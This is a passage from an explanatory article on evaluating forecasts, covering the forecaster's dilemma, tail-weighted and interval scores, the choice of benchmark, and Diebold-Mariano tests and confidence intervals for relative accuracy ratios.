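The most familiar outcome-dependent weight equals 1 for extreme outcomes and 0 for the rest. People apply it when they judge forecasters by whether they predicted a crash and ignore the years without one. Lerch and colleagues note that after the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press credited economists who had foreseen it with superior ability. An Italian court convicted six scientists over the lack of a warning before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, and they were acquitted only in 2015.

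Lerch and colleagues call the result the forecaster's dilemma. If forecasts are scored only when a catastrophe happens, a forecaster scores better by always predicting one. They simulated 10,000 outcomes with a variance of one and made a third of that variance predictable. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part and reports the correct distribution. The "extremist" has the same information but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The RMSEs in the table are the square roots of the mean squared errors in Lerch and colleagues' paper.

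| Score | Perfect | Extremist | Extremist / perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE, all outcomes | 0.82 | 2.64 | 3.2 |
| RMSE, top 5% of outcomes only | 1.46 | 1.27 | 0.87 |
| CRPS, all outcomes | 0.46 | 2.05 | 4.5 |
| CRPS, top 5% of outcomes only | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| CRPS weighted to thresholds above 1.64, all outcomes | 0.018 | 0.575 | 32 |

If only the extreme outcomes are scored, the extremist's CRPS is 18 per cent lower than the perfect forecast's. This happens because selecting high outcomes also selects large upward surprises that no forecaster could have predicted. Among the cases where the outcome was 2, the perfect forecast averages only 0.67, while the extremist's averages 3.17, which is slightly closer. The threshold-weighted CRPS ranks the two correctly because it also counts all the false alarms.

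The dilemma is worst when little is predictable. Lerch and colleagues found that when the signal was strong enough, the perfect forecaster scored best even on the extreme cases. They also consider it safe to select cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. An analyst may therefore examine the quarters in which a model predicted high inflation, but should not judge the model only on the quarters in which inflation was high.

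Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious remedy for point forecasts, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) later supplied one. It splits a loss such as the squared error into parts that each concentrate on one range of values and that forecasters cannot exploit by exaggerating.

### When the three ratios disagree

One model can have quite different ratios for RMSE, CRPS and tail-weighted CRPS, partly because the CRPS does not magnify large misses as squared error does. The eight-quarter example, which has an RMSE ratio of 0.71, would have a CRPS ratio of 0.80.

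The RMSE also ignores the spread of a forecast distribution. Besides their work on US inflation, Chernis and colleagues combined professional forecasts of euro-area growth. Most of their tree-based combinations had an RMSE within about 3 per cent of the benchmark's, but many had a significantly lower CRPS. Their best combination had narrower distributions than the benchmark, with more probability near the eventual outcomes.

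The disagreements are much larger in the Thai inflation study by Taveeapiradeecharoen and Arwatchanakarn. These are some of its ratios for forecasts one month ahead, over 212 months. The benchmark uses only two past values of inflation and leaves its coefficients nearly unrestricted.

| Candidate | RMSE | Both tails | Right tail | Left tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two past values, "horseshoe+" shrinkage | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
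| Two past values, "lasso" shrinkage | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 56 predictors, "horseshoe+" shrinkage | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 56 predictors, "ridge" shrinkage | 0.39 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| Drifting trend with changing volatility | 0.89 | 4.33 | 4.69 | 3.89 |

The last row plausibly shows good point forecasts with bad distributions, a problem that RMSE alone can't reveal. The drifting-trend model's RMSE was 11 per cent below the benchmark's, but its tail-weighted scores were about four times as high. If the benchmark's distributions were correct and had the same centre as the model's, a both-tails ratio of 4.33 would require the model's distributions to be about seven times too wide.

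The first two rows are harder to believe. Both candidates use the same two past values as the benchmark and differ from it only in how they pull the coefficients towards zero. With more than ten years of monthly data, that should hardly change the forecasts, and the tail-weighted ratios of 0.98 to 1.02 are consistent with that. The RMSE ratio should then also be close to one. It is for the lasso, but for the horseshoe+ it is 0.27. A few extreme simulation draws can distort the mean of a distribution while leaving its quantiles intact, so the figures are not impossible, but a mistake in the calculations seems at least as likely. The study's text also gives a right-tail ratio of 7.65 for a large model during the pandemic, where the table has 0.41.

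The 56-predictor horseshoe+ model is more convincing because all four of its ratios show an improvement over the benchmark. Its both-tails ratio is lower than either one-sided ratio, which can happen because the one-sided weights include the middle of the distribution, where this model's advantage was apparently smaller.

### Few quantiles and small ensembles

The sum over 19 quantiles only approximates the integral. For the normal candidate above, it gives 0.243 instead of 0.234 when the outcome is 2, and 2.53 instead of 2.44 when the outcome is 5. Most of this error cancels in the ratio, which is 1.21 instead of 1.23 when the outcome is 5.

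A more serious limitation is that the sum stops at the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles. Two forecasts that agree between those levels have identical scores, even if one gives a 4 per cent chance to a disaster that the other rules out. The both-tails weight is largest beyond those levels, but the sum includes no quantiles there.

Weather centres often issue an ensemble, a set of K simulated outcomes, instead of a distribution. The second formula then becomes

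(1/K) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2K²)) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

where the double sum includes each member's distance from itself, which is zero. Those zeros understate the spread. If the members are independent draws from the true distribution, the expected score is too high by a factor of 1 + 1/K, or 10 per cent for ten members and 2 per cent for fifty. A ten-member candidate would therefore have an expected ratio of about 1.08 against a fifty-member benchmark drawn from exactly the same distribution. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen give a "fair" version for small ensembles that replaces K² with K(K − 1), which removes the bias.

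The fair version compares the systems that generated the ensembles, but a user who will only ever receive ten members may prefer the ordinary score, since it reflects that the small ensemble is a worse forecast.

### The weighted interval score

Epidemiologists use a score closely related to the CRPS. During the COVID-19 pandemic, research teams sent their forecasts to a shared American hub as a median and a set of prediction intervals rather than full distributions. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) explains how to score forecasts in this format.

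An interval meant to contain the outcome with probability 1 − α has a score equal to its width, plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome misses it. Take an 80 per cent interval from 1 to 3, so α = 0.2. If the outcome is 2.5, the score is the width, 2. If it is 3.5, the score is 2 + 10 × 0.5 = 7. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines K such intervals with the median m:

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × (score of interval k)] / (K + ½).

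With these weights, the WIS is exactly the average quantile loss over the median and the interval endpoints, so it approximates the CRPS. The median and the hub's 11 intervals give 23 quantiles, with a few extra near the ends, so the tails count slightly more than in the CRPS. Across 26 models from the 2016/17 American influenza season, Bracher and colleagues found that the two scores agreed almost perfectly.

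The WIS counts interval widths and misses separately, so the source of a ratio is easy to see. Two of the influenza models had average scores of 0.25 and 0.35 percentage points one week ahead, a ratio of 0.71. Their intervals were similarly wide, and the second model scored worse mainly because more outcomes fell outside its intervals. The first model's 80 per cent intervals contained every outcome, while the second's contained 88 per cent. The model with the better score therefore had less accurate coverage, so a low ratio does not prove that a forecaster's stated probabilities are right.

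Like the CRPS, the WIS takes account of the distance between the forecast and the outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, one centred on 60 and a narrower one centred on 80, when the outcome is 190. The first gets a slightly better logarithmic score because its wider spread made 190 a little less improbable. But the second has a lower, and therefore better, WIS (87.8 against 103.9) because its quantiles were closer to 190. If the count were the number of hospital beds needed, the second forecast would probably have been more useful, though both were far too low.

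*A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) scores epidemic forecasts with the same 11 intervals and also computes an RMSE from the medians. This can create another disagreement between the ratios. The mean minimises expected squared error, while the median minimises expected absolute error, so scoring medians by RMSE puts a model with skewed distributions at a disadvantage.

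*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) objects that the usual WIS weights were chosen to approximate the CRPS and have no basis in any public health decision. τ² and the other standard tail weights have no such basis either. A hospital that knows how bad it is to be one bed short, relative to having one bed empty, could derive its own weights, and its ranking of the models might then differ.

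### How few observations reach the tail

Every period contributes to a tail-weighted score, but some periods are more informative than others. When the outcome is below the forecast 0.95 quantile, the loss at that level shows only how far the quantile was above the outcome. The loss penalises a quantile for being too low only when the outcome exceeds it, which should happen once in twenty periods.

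| Evaluation sample | Periods | Expected outcomes above a correct 0.95 quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Thai inflation, full sample | 212 | 10.6 |
| US inflation, Chernis and colleagues | 92 | 4.6 |
| European carbon price, Bastianin and colleagues | 58 | 2.9 |
| Thai inflation, pandemic only | 42 | 2.1 |

Even these counts may overstate the evidence, because extreme outcomes tend to cluster. Chernis and colleagues trace their model's advantage for US inflation to a single episode, the surge after the pandemic lockdowns. For the Thai pandemic months, the large horseshoe+ model's right-tail ratio of 0.39 may depend on two or three months with outcomes at the top of the distribution.

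Large samples do not remove the difficulty entirely. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen simulated 1,000 forecasts from each of five forecasters, one of whom knew the true distribution. When that distribution was skewed, the forecaster who knew it ranked only third on the unweighted CRPS. The ranking was correct with a million forecasts. In the smaller sample, about 25 outcomes would have exceeded a threshold set at the top 2.5 per cent.

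Researchers disagree about whether weighting is then worthwhile. In simulations with about five expected tail outcomes, Lerch and colleagues found that tests of weighted scores were generally no better at detecting the superior forecast than tests of unweighted ones. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) replies that a forecast may be good in the region a user cares about and poor everywhere else. An unweighted score could then lead the user to reject a forecast worth keeping. A flood agency therefore has good reason to ask for the tail-weighted ratio, but it will usually need more years of data to learn anything from it.

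## How the choice of benchmark sets the ratio

A relative score divides the candidate's score by the benchmark's, so a weaker benchmark lowers the ratio even when the candidate's forecasts stay the same.

The US Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) shows how large this effect can be. Each quarter the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks economists to forecast the economy. Stark (2010), in *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, compared the median forecast of output growth with three benchmarks, and Shin and Schor (2026) reproduced his results in *ForeComp*, a paper on forecast-comparison software. The no-change benchmark repeats the latest known growth rate. The other two are autoregressions, which predict growth from its own past values. The indirect autoregression fits an equation for one quarter ahead and applies it repeatedly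 to reach longer horizons, while the direct autoregression fits a separate equation for each horizon.

These are the RMSE ratios for 1985 to 2007, with the first official estimate of growth as the outcome. The p-values in brackets are from Diebold-Mariano tests. A small p-value means a gap this large would be unusual if the two forecasts had the same expected loss.

| | Current quarter | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters ahead | 3 quarters ahead | 4 quarters ahead |
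|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to no change | 0.681 (0.000) | 0.771 (0.001) | 0.782 (0.016) | 0.770 (0.025) | 0.736 (0.004) |
| Ratio to indirect autoregression | 0.806 (0.020) | 0.925 (0.443) | 0.986 (0.863) | 0.994 (0.911) | 0.981 (0.711) |
| Ratio to direct autoregression | 0.806 (0.020) | 0.933 (0.483) | 0.985 (0.861) | 0.993 (0.890) | 0.948 (0.287) |
| SPF RMSE (actual score) | 1.40 | 1.65 | 1.77 | 1.80 | 1.76 |

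Three quarters ahead, the economists' RMSE was 23 per cent below that of the no-change forecast but less than 1 per cent below that of either autoregression. The ratio of the indirect autoregression's RMSE to that of the no-change forecast was therefore also about 0.77 (0.770/0.994). A small regression on past growth rates did about as well as the economists at that horizon.

The survey clearly beats the autoregressions only in the current quarter, probably in part because the economists have newer information. They answer partway through the quarter, when some monthly figures on jobs and production are already out, whereas the autoregressions use only the growth rates of earlier quarters.

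### Persistence and the long-run mean

A no-change forecast, or persistence, does badly on output growth because a strong quarter says little about growth a year later. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Take a series with a stable mean and a variance of σ², and let ρ be the correlation between values h periods apart. The MSE of a forecast that always gives the mean is σ². The no-change forecast misses by the change in the series, so its MSE is

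2σ²(1 − ρ).

The no-change forecast is therefore better than the mean when ρ is above 0.5 and worse when ρ is below 0.5. If ρ is zero, the RMSE of the no-change forecast is √2 times that of the mean. Forecasting the mean every time would then give a ratio of 0.71 against no change, even though it predicts none of the movements in the series.

The quarterly series from the discussion of noise floors closes 20 per cent of the gap to its mean each quarter. The best forecast from its past values has an MSE of σ²(1 − ρ²), so the ratio of its RMSE to that of the no-change forecast is √((1 + ρ)/2).

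| Quarters ahead | ρ | No change against the mean | Best forecast against the mean | Best forecast against no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 1.09 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 1.29 | 0.99 | 0.76 |

The last two columns describe the same forecasts. Compared with the mean, they seem to lose nearly all their value by the eighth quarter. They seem to improve with the horizon when compared with the no-change forecast, because that forecast gets worse faster than they do.

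The formula also helps interpret the SPF table. Four quarters ahead, the indirect autoregression has a ratio of 0.75 to no change, which corresponds to a ρ of only about 0.13. The survey's ratio at that horizon, 0.736, is well below 1 but close to what a forecast of average growth would be expected to achieve.

### Which benchmarks are hard to beat

Most studies choose from a handful of benchmarks.

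| Benchmark | Forecast | Hard to beat | Easy to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | The latest value | Slow-moving series at short horizons, and many asset prices | Series that return quickly to their mean, or have strong seasons |
| Seasonal naive | The value from the same season a year ago | Regular seasonal cycles | Cycles whose size or timing varies |
| Long-run mean, or climatology | The historical average, often for that time of year | Long horizons | Short horizons, and series whose level has shifted |
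| Autoregression | A weighted combination of recent values and the mean | Stable series at most horizons | Sudden breaks, or cases where other data carry early news |
| Official or expert forecast | The published forecast | Cases where experts have fresh information | Cases where the published forecast is old or follows a fixed assumption |

An autoregression is usually a safer benchmark than persistence or climatology, because its forecasts can move from the former towards the latter as the horizon lengthens. However, its coefficient estimates may be poor if the history is short or unstable.

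The same forecasts can look better or worse depending on how hard the reference is to beat. Mittermaier (2007), in *The impact of using persistence as a reference on forecast skill*, compared two weather skill scores, one measured against random forecasts and the other against persistence, which assumes that tomorrow will be like today. She found persistence harder to beat and acknowledged that using it may make forecasts look worse. She still thought it the right comparison for an expensive weather model, since a persistence forecast costs nothing.

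For seasonal diseases, last year's value can be a surprisingly good forecast. *EpiGIS pro* (2026), a study of a disease-surveillance platform, tested the forecasting program Prophet on influenza counts 4, 8 and 12 weeks ahead. Against the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats last year's value, the better version of Prophet had RMSE ratios between 0.71 and 0.79 in the United States, but between 1.11 and 2.51 in Australia, Japan and Germany. Copying last year's figures was therefore more accurate in three of the four countries, which a comparison with only a weaker benchmark might not have shown.

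River forecasters have a similar problem with the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, a popular score. It equals 1 − r² with the long-run mean flow as the benchmark, which is easy to beat on a river with a strong seasonal cycle. *Benchmarking large-domain model performance under sampling uncertainty* (Gründemann, Knoben and colleagues, 2026) instead used 17 simple benchmarks to judge the US National Water Model in about 4,900 river basins. Some used typical flows for the time of year, others scaled the day's or month's rainfall, and the most complicated had two adjustable parameters. The benchmarks exposed considerable weaknesses in about a third of the basins used to calibrate the model, and in about half of those for which its developers had borrowed parameters from elsewhere. Some of those basins had respectable scores, so the scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

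Gründemann and colleagues used a set of benchmarks because the strongest one varies from region to region. It can also vary with the state of the river. In *How do I know if my forecasts are better?* (2015), Pappenberger, Ramos and colleagues recommended different benchmarks for the European Flood Awareness System depending on whether the river is rising or falling, and whether the horizon is below or above three days. The best benchmark overall ran the river model with the weather held at its latest observed state. They describe this as persistence in the weather rather than in the river, so the benchmark still accounts for water already on its way downstream.

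Comparing a candidate with an official forecast answers the more practical question of whether it improves on what decision-makers already have, but the benchmark must be calculated the same way throughout. The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub first combined forecasts from many research teams by taking their mean and later switched to the median. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* (2026) therefore rebuilt the official forecast with the median at every date, so that a candidate's ratio could not change midway just because the hub had changed its method.

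### No change from which value?

Even a "no change" forecast is ambiguous when the outcome is an average. If the target is next month's average oil price, the conventional no-change forecast is this month's average. But a forecaster on the last day of the month also knows that day's price, which is more recent.

*The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil* (2020), a Bank of Canada paper, shows that if prices are unpredictable, the best forecast is the last high-frequency value. For averaged economic series, it reports a theoretical gain in accuracy of up to 45 per cent over the conventional benchmark.

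That gain can be calculated for a price that changes by an independent random amount each day. With 21 trading days in a month and a variance of one for the daily changes, the MSE for next month's average is 14.0 if the forecast is this month's average and 7.5 if it is this month's last daily price. The RMSE ratio is √(7.5/14.0) = 0.73.

A candidate could therefore have a 27 per cent lower RMSE than "no change" just by using the daily price, even when no one can predict the direction of the price. Studies of monthly or quarterly averages of exchange rates, interest rates and commodity prices are open to this mistake, and a reader can usually spot it by checking which value the no-change forecast repeats.

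### Ten baselines for the same influenza forecasts

Epidemiologists usually call the benchmark a baseline. Stapper and Funk (2025), in *Mind the Baseline*, applied ten types of baseline to forecasts collected by COVID-19 and influenza hubs. The share of influenza models that performed better than the baseline ranged from 10 to 93 per cent, depending on the baseline used.

Stapper and Funk, in *R Interface to ForecastBaselines.jl*, the documentation for their software, describe ten types:

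| Baseline | How it forecasts |
|---|---|
| Constant | Repeats the last value |
| Marginal | Uses the distribution of past values, or of the most recent ones |
| Last similar dates | Averages values from the same part of earlier seasons |
| Kernel density | Smooths past values into a distribution |
| Least-squares trend | Extends a straight or curved trend |
| Increase-decrease-stable | Detects whether recent values are rising, falling or flat |
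| ARMA | Uses past values and past errors |
| INARCH | Predicts counts from earlier counts |
| ETS | Updates a level, and optionally a trend and seasons, by exponential smoothing |
| STL | Separates the series into trend, season and remainder |

The share of models that beat the baseline can range from 10 to 93 per cent without enormous differences between the baselines. If most of the submitted models have similar scores, a slightly better baseline can overtake many of them at once. Whether most models beat the baseline then depends mainly on which baseline is used.

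A baseline's name doesn't fully specify it either, because a distribution needs a spread as well as a centre. The software offers several ways to set the spread, including resampling the baseline's past errors and assuming a particular distribution. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics* (2026), a study of West Nile virus, describes the version used by the American influenza and COVID-19 hubs. Its median is the latest count. Its other quantiles come from past weekly changes and the same changes with their signs reversed, so that rises and falls are equally likely, and negative counts are ruled out. A hub that kept the same median but made the distribution far too narrow would give every candidate a better ratio.

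Stapper and Funk also found that some baselines changed the ranking of the models. That may seem impossible, since dividing every model's average score by the same number leaves their order intact. It becomes possible once a study averages ratios across places, as in this invented example with two states and two models:

| | Score in state 1 | Score in state 2 | Average ratio to baseline X | Average ratio to baseline Y |
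|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 40 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Model B | 20 | 30 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Baseline X | 20 | 40 | | |
| Baseline Y | 40 | 30 | | |

Both models have an average score of 25. Baseline X does well in state 1, so model B gets little credit there and A ranks higher. Baseline Y does badly in state 1 and well in state 2, so A's error of 40 in state 2 counts for more and B ranks higher. A geometric mean of the ratios would rank the models the same way under any baseline, as a later section explains. Rankings can also change if the models cover different weeks, because a baseline may have done badly in the weeks that one model skipped.

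No baseline met all of Stapper and Funk's criteria for a suitable one. One difficulty is that a well-calibrated baseline, whose stated probabilities match how often events happen, may still forecast poorly. The long-run distribution of influenza admissions is a likely example. It can correctly give how often admissions exceed some level over many years, yet be much too wide for a quiet week in summer. A baseline chosen only for its calibration could therefore be very easy to beat.

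*Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* notes that the right baseline for an epidemic is not obvious. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* used three baselines of varying complexity. The EPIFORGE guidelines, in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, ask researchers to justify their choice of baseline, and to use a published model if it has already shown a significant improvement over simpler ones. The last recommendation is the most useful, because it stops researchers from claiming credit for beating a benchmark that earlier models had already beaten.

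### Matching the cases

A ratio is fair only if the candidate and the benchmark forecast the same outcomes. Suppose the candidate in the eight-quarter example had issued no forecast for quarter five, when the benchmark missed by 1.6 points. The candidate's RMSE over the other seven quarters would be 0.483. Dividing this by the benchmark's RMSE over all eight quarters gives 0.64, but dividing it by the benchmark's RMSE over the same seven gives the 0.92 found earlier.

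Teams in forecast hubs often join late or miss weeks, so their models' average scores can cover different sets of forecasts. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* compares models in pairs, dividing one's average weighted interval score by the other's using only the forecasts that both provided. It then averages each model's ratios against all the others and divides the result by the same average for the baseline. This prevents a team from gaining an advantage simply by skipping weeks that were hard to forecast for every model. It can't fully correct for missing weeks, because a model may be unusually good in the weeks its team chose to enter.

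Missing data can also affect the ratio. For the SPF table, Shin and Schor dropped the two of 92 quarters that had missing values. When they replicated a different study, they followed its practice of setting undefined errors to zero. If the outcome is missing, this makes both errors zero and leaves the ratio unchanged, though it lowers both RMSEs and makes the sample look longer than it is. If only the candidate's forecast is missing, the candidate gets the same zero error as it would for a perfect forecast.

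The two forecasts should also use information from the same date. Profumo (2018), in *The Accuracy of the Survey of Professional Forecasters for the Euro Area*, argues that a realistic benchmark should use only the data that forecasters had when they answered. An autoregression fitted to today's revised figures uses numbers that nobody had at the time. Having later data may still be useful, as it is for economists who see monthly data before the quarter ends, but a study should present this as an advantage in information, not as evidence of a better model.

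### Which version of the outcome?

Economic statistics are revised after they are first published, so a forecast can have several errors for the same quarter. Stark therefore scored the SPF against several versions of the outcome. The survey's current-quarter ratio to the no-change forecast was 0.681 with the first estimate and 0.778 with the estimate published one quarter later. Its ratio to the autoregressions rose from 0.806 to 0.878, and the p-value rose from 0.020 to 0.070, so the result was no longer significant at the conventional 5 per cent level.

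If the revisions were noise unrelated to any forecast, they would add the same amount to every MSE and push the ratios towards one. The table's figures imply that the revisions added about 0.90 to the survey's MSE, 0.69 to the autoregressions' and 0.49 to the no-change forecast's. The survey was therefore especially close to the first estimate, plausibly because the economists and the government statisticians were working from much the same early monthly data. At three quarters ahead, where the economists had no such data, the survey's ratio to the no-change forecast fell slightly, from 0.770 to 0.758.

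The right version depends on the purpose. A bond trader may care about the first estimate because markets react to it, while a central bank probably cares more about what the economy actually did. It is important to choose the version before seeing the ratios, or to report several. The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecast Error Statistics for the Survey of Professional Forecasters* includes the forecasts and outcomes, so readers can check other combinations.

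Revisions also affect the data that go into a model. Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, tested this by refitting eight models of US inflation every month, once with the figures available at the time and once with today's revised figures. Both sets of forecasts had the same final inflation figures as their target, so the experiment isolates the effect of the inputs. Over slightly more than 200 forecasts at each horizon of 3, 6 and 12 months, the differences in accuracy were small and rarely statistically significant in Diebold-Mariano tests.

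This is reassuring for studies of consumer price inflation that use revised data, but it may not hold for other series. Revisions to the inflation rate that Agyekum and Obese forecast had a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. Output growth, which statisticians revise much more, would be a harder test.

In Agyekum and Obese's most dramatic result, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, relied heavily on a second inflation measure, the PCE index, when it used revised data, but gave the index almost no weight when it used real-time data. They attribute this reliance largely to hindsight. However, their data show revisions to annual PCE inflation of up to 11 percentage points, which is hard to believe for a country whose inflation rate rarely reached that level. A change in the index's base year, mistakenly treated as a change in prices, could produce such numbers.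 If that happened, the random forest may have given the real-time PCE series little weight because the series contained errors.

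## The Diebold-Mariano test and the uncertainty of a ratio

In the eight-quarter example, r = 0.71 measures how far ahead the candidate was in those quarters. It doesn't show how much the result might change if the same two forecasters faced eight other quarters. Economists usually address this with the Diebold-Mariano (DM) test, which compares the gap in accuracy between two forecasts with the gap's sampling error.

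### The loss differential

The test works with the loss differential d, the candidate's loss minus the benchmark's in a single period. With squared errors, the example gives:

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | −0.11 | 0.07 | −0.13 | −0.16 | −1.92 | 0.09 | 0.07 | −0.13 |

The average, d̄, is −0.2775. It equals the candidate's MSE minus the benchmark's, which can be rewritten as

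d̄ = (r² − 1) × benchmark's MSE.

Since the benchmark's MSE is positive, d̄ is negative exactly when r is below one. The CRPS has no square root, so r replaces r², and the conclusion is the same.

A squared-error differential also factors into two parts. Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, traces the idea to work from around 1940:

d = (candidate error − benchmark error) × (candidate error + benchmark error).

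The first bracket is the difference between the two forecasts, and the second is twice the difference between their midpoint and the outcome. A differential is therefore large only when the forecasts differ and the outcome is far from their midpoint. In quarter five, the brackets are −0.8 and 2.4, so the differential is −1.92.

### The statistic and its assumptions

The DM statistic is the average differential divided by its standard error:

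DM = d̄ / (σ̂ / √P),

where σ̂² is an estimate of the long-run variance of d. The null hypothesis is that the expected differential is zero. If that is true and P is large, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level rejects equality when DM is below −1.96 or above 1.96.

Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, designed the test to work with almost any loss function. The forecast errors may be biased, non-normal, correlated over time and correlated between the two forecasts. Allowing for correlation between forecasts is essential because real forecasters face the same surprises.

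The test places few restrictions on the forecast errors because its assumptions concern the differential d. It requires d to be stationary and only weakly dependent, and the average of d to obey a central limit theorem (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024, *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*).

Stationarity requires a stable mean, among other things. Suppose the candidate was much better before 2008 and no better afterwards. The standard formula then treats this shift as noise, which inflates σ̂ and pulls DM towards zero. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that when the mean changes over time, the test's probability of rejecting a true null of equal average accuracy falls to zero in large samples, and the test can also become worse at detecting real differences.

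Weak dependence means that the dependence between the differentials of two periods fades as the periods get further apart. Without it, a long sample may contain only a few effectively independent observations. For forecasts one period ahead, analysts often assume that the differentials are uncorrelated over time, so σ̂ is the standard deviation of d. At longer horizons, σ̂ must also include the autocovariances, which are difficult to estimate well in short samples.

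### One quarter drives both the ratio and its uncertainty

The example's forecasts are one quarter ahead, so take σ̂ to be the ordinary standard deviation, 0.628. The standard error is 0.628 / √8 = 0.222, and

DM = −0.2775 / 0.222 = −1.25.

The two-sided p-value from the normal distribution is about 0.21, so equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least this large in roughly one sample in five. The 29 per cent reduction in RMSE is therefore not significant at any conventional level.

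Quarter five accounts for 86 per cent of the total differential and 85 per cent of its variance. Leaving it out raises r to 0.92 but moves DM only from −1.25 to −1.08, so the quarter makes the candidate look much better without adding much evidence that it beats the benchmark.

A larger miss by the benchmark wouldn't make the result significant. If the benchmark had missed by 16 points in quarter five instead of 1.6, r would be 0.09 and DM would be −1.07. As a single differential grows, it increases the average and the standard error in almost the same proportion, and with eight periods DM approaches −√(8/7), or −1.07. The candidate would need more than one large success to produce a significant result. If the same pattern of differentials continued, with one bad benchmark miss in every eight quarters, DM would pass −1.96 after about 20 quarters.

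### Two intervals for the same ratio

Readers often want a range of plausible ratios, which a p-value doesn't give. Statisticians have two standard methods for calculating this range, and the two methods give very different results for the eight quarters.

The delta method treats the ratio as approximately a straight-line function of the two average losses near their observed values. It works better on the logarithm of r, which makes 0.5 and 2 equally far from one and keeps the limits positive. Dividing each forecaster's losses by that forecaster's own average loss gives

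standard error of log r = ½ × sd(candidate loss / candidate MSE − benchmark loss / benchmark MSE) / √P.

Here the standard deviation is 0.893, so the standard error is 0.158. The logarithm of 0.711 is −0.341, and adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives −0.651 to −0.032. Exponentiating these limits gives a 95 per cent interval for r of 0.52 to 0.97.

This interval excludes one, although the DM test didn't reject equality.

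The second method inverts the test by keeping every possible ratio that the test would not reject. *Ratios* (Franz, 2007) explains this approach, which goes back to the statistician E. C. Fieller. To test whether the true ratio is R, we multiply each benchmark loss by R², subtract the result from the candidate's loss, and compute the DM statistic from these new differentials. When R = 1, this is the ordinary DM test.

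| Ratio being tested (R) | Statistic | Rejected at 5 per cent? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4.83 | Yes |
| 0.58 | 1.96 | Lower limit |
| 0.71 | 0 | No |
| 1.00 | −1.25 | No |
| 1.50 | −1.74 | No |
| 2.00 | −1.89 | No |
| 2.58 | −1.96 | Upper limit |
| 5.00 | −2.03 | Yes |

The interval is 0.58 to 2.58. Its lower end is close to the delta method's, but at its upper end the candidate's true RMSE would be more than twice the benchmark's.

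The methods disagree because they measure the noise at different ratios. The delta method measures it at the observed ratio of 0.71, where the benchmark's losses are multiplied by 0.51. This shrinks quarter five's differential from −1.92 to −0.65 and the standard deviation from 0.63 to 0.25. The inverted test measures the noise separately at each ratio. As R rises, the benchmark's large loss in quarter five gets more weight, so the standard error grows almost as fast as the gap and the statistic barely changes. In a large sample, the plausible ratios would lie close together, so the noise would be similar at all of them and the two intervals would nearly coincide.

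Neither interval is very reliable here. The upper limit of 2.58 exists only because the statistic levels off at −2.06, just past the critical value of −1.96. Replacing 1.96 with 2.36, the usual critical value for an average of eight independent observations, gives an interval that starts at about 0.56 and has no upper limit. Franz explains that this happens whenever the denominator, here the benchmark's MSE, isn't significantly different from zero. The benchmark's true MSE clearly isn't zero, since its forecasts missed by at least 0.3 points every quarter. But the estimated MSE comes mostly from one quarter, and the normal approximation can't take into account that none of the errors was near zero.

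The delta method always produces a finite interval, which hides this problem. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch, 2019) reports simulations in which the method's intervals contained the true ratio far less often than they should have when the denominator's mean was close to zero. In some cases, coverage came reasonably close to the stated level only with more than 100,000 observations.

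The denominator is rarely that close to zero in forecast comparisons. If the benchmark's errors are normal and independent, its MSE is about √(P/2) standard errors above zero. That is 2.0 with eight forecasts, which is borderline, and 6.8 with the 92 quarters of the US inflation study by Chernis and colleagues. Research on which method to prefer is mixed, probably because the denominators differ. *Frequentist Analogues of Priors and Posteriors* (2026) cites simulations in which Fieller's method did much better than the delta method, but for a ratio of regression coefficients, where the denominator can be near zero. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) compared the two methods on samples of 20 to 2,000. Fieller's intervals were more accurate for some small samples, but a bias-corrected delta method was generally comparable, and the paper recommends it for its simplicity.

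*A comparison of stretched-grid and limited-area modelling for data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2025) builds an interval for the RMSE skill score by repeatedly resampling the forecasts and recalculating the score, then checks whether the interval contains zero. Resampling wouldn't help with the eight quarters. About one in three resamples would omit quarter five, and about one in four would include it at least twice, so the interval would mostly reflect how often that quarter was drawn.

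*GraphCast* (2022), which introduced a machine-learning weather model, uses a more cautious method. It calculates one confidence interval for the difference between the two RMSEs and another for the benchmark's RMSE, then combines their endpoints into an interval for the skill score. If the first two intervals each have 97.5 per cent confidence, the skill score's interval has at least 95 per cent. The paper bases its claims of significance on a test of the RMSE difference rather than on this interval.

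### How far below one a ratio must fall

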